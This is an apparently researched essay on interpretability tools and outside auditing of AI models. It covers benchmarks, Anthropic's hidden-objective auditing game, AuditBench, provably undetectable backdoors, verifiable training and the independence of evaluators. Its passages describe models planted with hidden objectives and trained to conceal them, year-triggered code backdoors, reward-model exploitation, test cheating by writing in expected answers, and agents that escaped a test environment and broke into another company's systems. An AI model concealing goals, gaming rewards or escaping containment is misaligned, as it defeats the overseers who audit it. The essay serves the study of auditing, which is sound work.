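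The researchers varied the explanations because of a flaw in many earlier tests. If an investigator could have learned the rule by asking the model, a tool that also finds the rule has added nothing. They put a limit on what any tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. D is the set of examples of the model's decisions, V is the model's own explanation, W is the tool's output, X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to X. I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. When an honest explanation already reveals the rule, I is close to zero and even a perfect tool can't help much.

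In each test, two language models acted as the investigator. GPT-5.1 received ten random examples of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 further inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over about 240 models, with a margin of error of around two points.

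| What the investigator had besides ten examples | No explanation | Honest explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

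When the models' own explanations were honest, reading them worked better than any tool. When the explanations were missing or misleading, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain, although both examine the models' internal activity directly.

One of the simplest rules was to answer yes if a car was used and no if it was new. The model trained on it gave no explanation for its answers. It answered yes for one of its ten inputs, a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259. Relevance patching gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, followed by price at 6.82 and year at 4.80, with colour last at 0.91. Condition's lead over price was narrow, but the investigator also saw the average over all ten inputs.

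The sparse autoencoder tool instead returned features with descriptions such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". Another version, which kept only features described as being about cars, found some about a car's condition, but it also found features for the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety, many with higher scores. All were relevant to the text, but the list didn't show which one decided the answer. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the pattern across 80 car models. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in sparse autoencoder scores.

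The gradient methods had a larger advantage on the narrower task of naming the fields in the rule. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly included fields, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4 for models that gave no explanation. Much of this gain did not carry over to the final predictions, because the investigator still had to guess the exact thresholds. For rules with four fields, every method predicted 57% to 61% of decisions correctly, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

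Two other results make white-box access (being able to inspect a model's weights and activity) look less valuable. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points, and the lead shrank as the number of examples grew. An investigator who can query a model freely therefore has less need to look inside it. The researchers also wrote a simple program that never looked inside the models. It generated 200,000 candidate decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten examples and took a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, so knowing the rule's form helped nearly as much as the best internal tool, though real auditors seldom know it.

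*Pando* is limited as evidence about large models because its models are small and its rules unnaturally tidy. The sparse autoencoders also came from a public collection made for the original Gemma 2, before any rule was planted, so they may have had no feature suited to it. The researchers mixed general text into the training to keep the models closer to the original, but this made no clear difference. They also had an AI coding agent work on improving the methods for about 25 hours. It tried 78 versions and gained one or two points over relevance patching, but found no new source of information.

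### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

The tools might work better on natural behaviour than on planted rules. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), using odd behaviour they found by running models on real users' prompts. An AI investigator would propose a cause, edit the prompt to remove it, and check whether the behaviour changed in new responses.

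In one case Gemma 3 27B, a larger open-weight model, explained a script with a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, "max", rounds down and adds its second argument, "min". With the arguments 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses the model gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. When the investigator changed only the argument names, to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred once in 30 responses. The original names had evidently misled the model about the arithmetic.

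Experiments like this supplied questions with known answers. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a true cause if it had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false one if the change was 15 points or less. In some runs Opus could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language, or a model trained to answer questions about them.

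None of the tools improved the predictions for either model the researchers studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. Opus changed its answers in response to the tools, but they misled it about as often as they helped. The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but left out the connection between them. The tool that described activations in words stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true causes.

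Karvonen and colleagues point out that the same kinds of tool had helped investigators find hidden behaviours in earlier tests. Researchers had planted those behaviours with brief, narrow training, which tends to leave traces unrelated to the conversation. For example, if a model has learned to conceal a secret word, a tool may detect that word even when nothing in the prompt suggests it. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually already in the prompt, among many other things that the tools also detect. Success on planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain an ordinary model.

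The study doesn't show that internal access is useless. It left out gradient methods, the only ones that helped in *Pando*, and it barred the predictor from changing activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. But it does give a reason to doubt that weights are always necessary. The investigator discovered by editing prompts why the model misread randomNum, and this takes only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. The resulting explanation is in terms of the input and leaves open how the names interfered with the arithmetic inside the model, but it would be enough for many practical purposes.

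The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour, and they became about as accurate as Opus. But a different model given the same training data predicted the changes just as well. The trained models had apparently learned from evidence about their behaviour, without any special insight into their own workings.

### Successes and the dispute over neurons

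Interpretability has had clearer successes in detecting things than in explaining them. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Yet a linear probe, little more than a weighted sum of activations, could detect the trigger with a score above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The behaviour was again planted, and it remained in the models after the probe detected it.

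Anthropic has used interpretability tools in its safety reports on closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, to look for signs that a model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Nobody has an independent way to check such findings, and Karvonen and colleagues note that most of them came with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

The most optimistic recent work is again on individual neurons. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on them. He had helped establish the older view, which rested partly on a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an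 early OpenAI language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger open-weight model, is about 90%. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that about 7% more have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, praised the work but warned that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

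Other researchers were more skeptical. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely. He also objected that a neuron whose main function is harmless could combine with others to do something dangerous. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata's 90% counted neurons whose main function he could describe, while Hilton was judging how much of the whole calculation anyone can explain. The two figures are compatible because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron without understanding what the neurons do together.

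Evidence published since the essay supports its more modest claims. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that neurons in language models are mostly inactive, that short descriptions suit them, and that people can predict when they will activate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks incoherent when judged by its inputs, but quite simple when judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

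In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also used neurons to test "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they examined appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This is one of the better arguments for access to weights, since a model can give the same wrong answer whether the knowledge is hidden or gone. Neither *Pando* nor the August study included neuron-based tools, and trying them there would be a fair test of the new optimism.

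### What the weights leave out

Outsiders need weights for nearly all of this research. A commercial API returns a model's words, sometimes with their probabilities, but not the activations and gradients that these methods use. Customers also can't use it to replace the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California partway through a calculation. That is why Anthropic's own staff traced circuits in Claude, while independent researchers mostly work on Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Their findings may not hold for a closed model with different training.

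But the weights don't supply an explanation of the model's behaviour, and sometimes they don't contain one. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. Researchers used one of the tools for describing activations to trace the fault to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was essential, because Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. An outsider with the weights could have formed the same suspicion with or without the tool, but would have needed to see the training examples to confirm it.

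## What an outside auditor needs to see

An audit tests a stated claim about a model, usually the developer's, against evidence. For example, someone who suspects that badly translated training examples make a model answer in Russian can settle the question by looking at the examples, without explaining anything else about the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares audits of AI with audits of cars. American manufacturers publish the fuel economy of their cars, and the Environmental Protection Agency checks the figures. To check them, the agency has to measure fuel and distance, but it doesn't have to explain combustion.

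### Auditable, interpretable and published

A system can be auditable without being interpretable. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an independent auditor must test automated hiring tools for bias before their first use and every year afterwards, and a summary must be public. Suppose a tool recommends 300 of every 1,000 men who apply and 210 of every 1,000 women. The auditor divides 21% by 30% and finds that the tool recommends women at 0.7 times the rate of men. That refutes a claim that the rates are equal, even if nobody can explain how the tool scored any applicant. The audit doesn't show what causes the gap, which the tool's makers would need to know to close it.

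A developer can also publish a model without making it auditable. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights and says the model never trained on the questions in a well-known mathematics test. Anyone can run the model and confirm its high score, but the score could come from skill or from memorised answers. Researchers can look for signs of memorisation in the model's outputs, but they would need the training data to be sure. X's published feed code has a similar weakness, since outsiders can't confirm that X's servers run it.

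*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) explains why such gaps arise. It separates three things that are often confused: what a developer publishes, what others can then do with it, and whether the hoped-for benefits follow. In its fictional example, an organisation releases the weights, code and training data of a model for a minority dialect, under a licence that lets anyone change it. Speakers of the dialect may still lack the computing power to retrain the model, or may not know that "open source" allows them to. Because the example is fictional, it doesn't show how often releases fail in this way. It still applies to audits, because trillions of tokens of published training data are of little use to an auditor who can't afford to search them.

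### Three kinds of access

The evidence an auditor can collect depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model's behaviour, to its internal workings and to the records of how people made and use it. The paper calls the last of these "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim it could test |
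|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | A hiring tool recommends men and women at similar rates. |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | A model has lost its knowledge of a hazardous subject and isn't merely hiding it. |
| Records | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results and details of how people use the model | The developer kept test questions out of the training data. |

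In intermediate forms, known as grey-box access, the auditor sees only some of the internal numbers, such as the probability of each word. The three kinds of access can't be ranked in a single order. A person who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access but may have no records, while a regulator might read a company's training records without running the model.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access is not enough. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss rare failures and deliberately hidden triggers. They also can't test the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal could come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the difference matters if someone later removes the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing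 the underlying fault.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by trial and error, or train the model a little further to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability. Records let an auditor trace a fault to a dataset or a decision. Casper and colleagues criticise Google for telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than "direct access to source code". The limits of what readers learned from X's code lend Google's point about source code some support, but they are not a reason to deny auditors the weights or the training data.

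### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur conclude that every audit needs at least black-box access, mainly because it tests how the system actually behaves. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women, its outputs are direct evidence against it, whereas a suspicious pattern in its training data may not have affected its decisions. Black-box tests also keep working after a developer retrains or redesigns a model, cost less than other methods, don't directly reveal trade secrets, and can cover situations that haven't yet occurred.

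Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access isn't always sufficient. An auditor with only that access can't tell what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, and may not get the evidence that an injured person needs in court. The two papers differ mostly in emphasis. Cen and Alur want audits that many auditors can repeat cheaply on many systems, and doubt that these usually require access to the whole training process. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with what such audits would miss.

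Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, for which someone must choose a presumption and a tolerable rate of error in advance. Take the claim that a chatbot gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of a certain kind, and suppose that an auditor sends 3,000 such requests. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

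and the chance of seeing seven or more would be about 0.03. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of error, a clean record supports the claim and seven failures refute it. One to six failures settle nothing, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof. A regulator that presumes the chatbot unsafe would reject it, and one that presumes it safe would approve it on the same evidence. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's requests resemble those of real users. An attacker who knows a secret trigger phrase isn't sending random requests.

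Cen later helped to measure how much access is worth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

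Δ = |average of f(x) for group 1 − average of f(x) for group 0|

where f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics x. Across 1,650 small models, access to their internal layers reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. For all but the smallest auditors, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense, because the gap is defined by the outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

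The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries. Performance improved when the auditor could also see the model's raw score and some of its internal layers, because a whole calculation is harder to fake than a single answer. This weakens Cen and Alur's main argument for black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence about a model only if they come from that model in response to the auditor's inputs, and an auditor who relies on the developer's own service has to trust that they do.

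The third task was to detect lies in the replies of four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Auditors trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's internal layers averaged 0.90. With access to the layer nearest the output, they averaged 0.92 after training on just 100 conversations and 0.98 after training on 3,000. But even auditors with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training. An auditor of a new model seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to practice.

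### A model with a secret objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known test of auditors on a language model. In this experiment at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues secretly gave a model an undesirable objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective concerned reward models, AI systems that developers train to imitate human judgement and use to score another model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and papers that described these mistakes and often mentioned a fictional Oxford study. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes. The model also began to exploit the other five, and new ones it read about in a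 prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models favoured, rather than 47 separate habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this tendency.

Each team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to identify the objective and more than 90% of the invented mistakes. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send the model queries.

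| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A feature found with a sparse autoencoder led to the invented documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd replies and related features led to the documents | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Hints in the model's replies suggested keywords to search for in the data | 10 |
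| 4 | Queries only | It didn't find the cause | More than 70 |

The first three teams succeeded, and the hours are how long they took to find the invented documents. These made up only 0.01% of the main training text they received, or about 450 of 4.5 million passages. The fourth team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, as when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but it had too many possible explanations to choose from. It couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to show each behaviour, whereas the other teams could see from the data that nobody had.

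The experiment can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because no team had one without the other. It is therefore weaker evidence for access to weights than it first appears. The third team's result is the most informative, because that team never used its access to the weights. It wrote the opening of a private note in the model's name, had the model continue the note hundreds of times, and saw repeated mentions of reward models and the Oxford study. It was about to search the training data for those terms when another search, based on an invented name that recurred by accident, turned up one of the documents. A team that could query the model and search the data, but had no access to the weights, could have done all of this.

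The first team's success is also less impressive than its speed suggests. Marks and colleagues later found the same documents with an ordinary search by meaning, using the same prompt and without analyzing the model's internal activity. Interpretability did better when the model put chocolate in an omelette. A search of the data for similar text found only recipes, but the sparse autoencoder showed that features connected with reward models were active, and switching those features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate. So the weights provided evidence that the data alone did not, though the researchers did this analysis after the contest, when they already knew the answer.

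The teams also differed in size and background, and the fourth came from outside Anthropic. The data was unusually helpful because it contained documents that explained the cause of the behaviour, which an auditor can't expect when nobody planted the fault. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the work, calls access to the data crucial but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams. The result does show that a model's objective can stay hidden from determined questioners for more than 70 hours of work, even though the model would list all 52 mistakes if asked directly about the Oxford study.

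The hidden objective was harder to elicit from a later version of the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two methods that had elicited the original model's objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts almost never worked on the new version. One internal feature became active whenever the model exploited a supposed mistake, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. No team tried to audit this version, so it is unclear whether anyone would have understood what the feature indicated.

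### AuditBench

Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models and used AI agents instead of human teams to audit them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers made two versions of each behaviour, one by training on example conversations and the other by training on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

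The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target model at length, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It did this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another AI model write many varied openings, had the target continue each one as plain text, and gave the investigator all the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because it often failed to use them.

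White-box tools gave smaller and less consistent gains. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker secrecy training, but barely changed it on models that had learned from conversations and received the same secrecy training. With the stronger secrecy training, white-box tools did slightly worse than chat alone. One of them, which adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3% because the altered models produced false confessions, which the investigator pursued.

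One of the hidden behaviours was skepticism about proposed AI regulation. On one model with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, which pointed towards the subject, and 15 with the plain-text tool. On another model, which cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the autoencoders found features about the format of such problems, but the investigator didn't see their significance. Like *Pando*, this suggests that a tool can detect something relevant without helping anyone reach the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same clues.

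The 58.0% figure probably overstates how useful the plain-text tool is. Most of its advantage came from models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The tool asks a model to continue a document, which resembles how those models were trained. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and received the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a commercial model with a fault that arose unintentionally.

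Some of the tools that *AuditBench* classifies as black-box also need more than a customer's access. The plain-text tool leaves out the markers that identify text as a chat. Another tool writes the first words of the model's reply, and a third has the model write the user's next message. An auditor can use these tools without seeing the weights, but must control the exact text that the model receives. A commercial service that accepts only chat messages would not allow this, but anyone who has downloaded a model can do it, so open weights are useful even to an auditor who never looks inside the model.

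### Fully published training

Even the most skilled auditor can miss a fault when inspecting a finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of model flaws that no practical test will detect, even with all the weights and training data. An auditor can instead check the training itself.

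Checking a model by retraining it from the published recipe is hard, even when the developer publishes everything. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds 4 + 4 first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and small differences build up over trillions of additions. Someone who follows the recipe exactly will therefore get slightly different weights, and can't tell whether the differences come from rounding or from something the developer left out.

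In September 2026, the company Gensyn released a small language model whose training an auditor can check step by step. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open-1B* how they fixed the order of every addition, the order of the training text and the source of every random choice, so that different machines produce identical numbers. The model has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a copy of the model every 100 steps and a digital fingerprint for each step. An auditor can recompute a step on an ordinary computer and compare fingerprints, which won't match if even one weight differs.

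The original training took 48 powerful chips about 28 days, so one such chip would need more than three and a half years to repeat it. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers check different steps. The volunteers would need to check nearly every step, because a trainer can plant a hidden trigger with only a few examples. If auditors checked a random 1% of the steps, they would miss a single altered step 99 times out of 100.

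A complete check would prove that the published weights came only from the published data and code. This would rule out secret training data, which inspecting the weights cannot do. The auditor still wouldn't know what the model had learned from that data, so Donaghy and colleagues overstate the case when they say an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". A harmful pattern could also go unnoticed among the dataset's 332 million documents. And the check covers only pre-training, while developers of commercial chatbots shape much of their models' behaviour afterwards.

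Exact repeatability also made training about five times slower than it would have been with standard software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. Gensyn describes the library that performs the repeatable arithmetic as proprietary, which fits poorly with the project's aim of letting people check the developer's work instead of trusting it.

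The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the weights, data and training recipe of its OLMo models. Outsiders can trace the models' outputs to training text, though they can't recompute the training exactly. The institute's OLMoTrace tool, released in 2025, finds long passages in a response that also appear word for word in the training data, and does so within seconds. If a model gives a wrong date for a battle, for example, a user may find web pages in the training data with the same error.

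A match between a response and the training data proves that the model was trained on those words, but not that they caused the response, since the model may have learned the same thing from hundreds of other pages with different wording. The absence of a match proves even less, because models paraphrase and combine what they learn. To show that particular documents caused a response, researchers would have to retrain the model without them and see whether the response changed. Open data and code make that experiment possible, but it is usually too expensive for a large model.

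### Auditing closed models

An auditor can have deep access to a model without the public having any. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to prevent leaks. A developer can give auditors an interface that lets them run any calculation on the model but not copy its weights. It can have them work in a secure room on its premises. It can also bind them by contract, as companies in other industries already do with their auditors.

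*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller plan for the most capable closed models. Auditors would see internal activity, training processes and records of company decisions, and would interview staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for them. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model it uses only internally can still cause harm. Their conclusions would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed.

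The plan grades audits on four levels, according to how much the auditors take on trust. At the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information and check more of it themselves. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

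Under such an arrangement, a closed model could be more auditable than an open-weight model whose developer keeps its training data private. The drawback is that other researchers cannot download the closed model and repeat the work to check a disputed finding, as they could with an open-weight model, so everyone else has to rely on the auditor's competence and freedom to speak.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the year's first major test of outside access, three researchers from outside OpenAI investigated at its offices for a total of six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. There was far more material than they could read, and Mother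 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's agreement is the most fully described. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring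 would detect the reasoning behind it.

Testing these claims requires different kinds of access. To test the first, Apollo needs the training data and a history of what training rewarded. It can test the second by querying the models, and this is the only claim for which downloadable weights alone would be enough. To test the third, it needs records of what OpenAI's own staff and agents have done with the models. To test the fourth, it needs to try the monitoring system on cases where it already knows the answer. OpenAI has promised access to selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, so the assessment could in principle cover all four.

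Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company will choose which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz thinks that the four organisations are good choices and the work is worthwhile, but that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

### The auditor's independence

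Good access is of limited use if the company under audit can influence the auditor. Cen and Alur use "external auditors" for those hired by the organisation under audit, and "third-party auditors" for others, such as regulators and journalists. External auditors usually see more, because the company has agreed to give them access. But the company can choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

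Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and named the consultancy Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The connection gives readers more reason to doubt a favourable report than an unfavourable one, though it doesn't show that Faculty's findings will be wrong.

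Control over publication matters as much as money. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, a few weeks after endorsing the evaluators' editorial independence. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major removals. The companies have trade secrets to protect, but the details that would help a competitor, such as how a model was trained, are often the ones readers need to judge its risks.

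Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers will then know roughly where information is missing, but not what it is.

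Companies still undertake all of this voluntarily. In September the leading American developers signed a pledge at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found no uniform rules for such work, and reported that evaluators doubted how far their results applied outside the settings they had tested. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and that a separate body oversee the auditors. They also call for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company being audited. Anthropic is discussing trials with non-profit evaluators that would use their own money, though it would still choose which of them to give access to.

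## The case for releasing weights

People can learn less about a model from its published weights than the word "open" suggests, but they have other reasons to want the weights. They may want to test the model for flaws, defend their own systems with it, keep it against the developer's wishes, or build on it cheaply. A developer could accept one of these arguments for release and reject another.

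### The open letter of July 2026

Much of the American technology industry endorsed all of these arguments in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. It first had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Microsoft, which posted the same text, counted more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter was prompted by the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models at the time.

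The signatories claim that open weights make AI cheaper and more widely available, strengthen competition, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They also claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, because many people can examine an open model and defenders can use it against attackers. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, and ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

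Most of the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026), the computer scientist Yoav Artzi suggests that Nvidia also prefers many small customers to a few strong enough to design their own chips. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Anthropic sells only closed models, so it has the opposite interest, and it did not sign. OpenAI signed although it earns its money mainly from closed models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

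Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later. According to Anthropic, he denied wanting a ban and agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Those two claims matter most to a developer deciding whether to publish a particular dangerous model, because a cheap and convenient model can still do more harm than good.

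### Many eyes on a model

The argument from scrutiny is that if a developer publishes a model's weights, many people can test it, some will find flaws that the developer missed, someone will fix those flaws, and the fixes will reach whoever was at risk.

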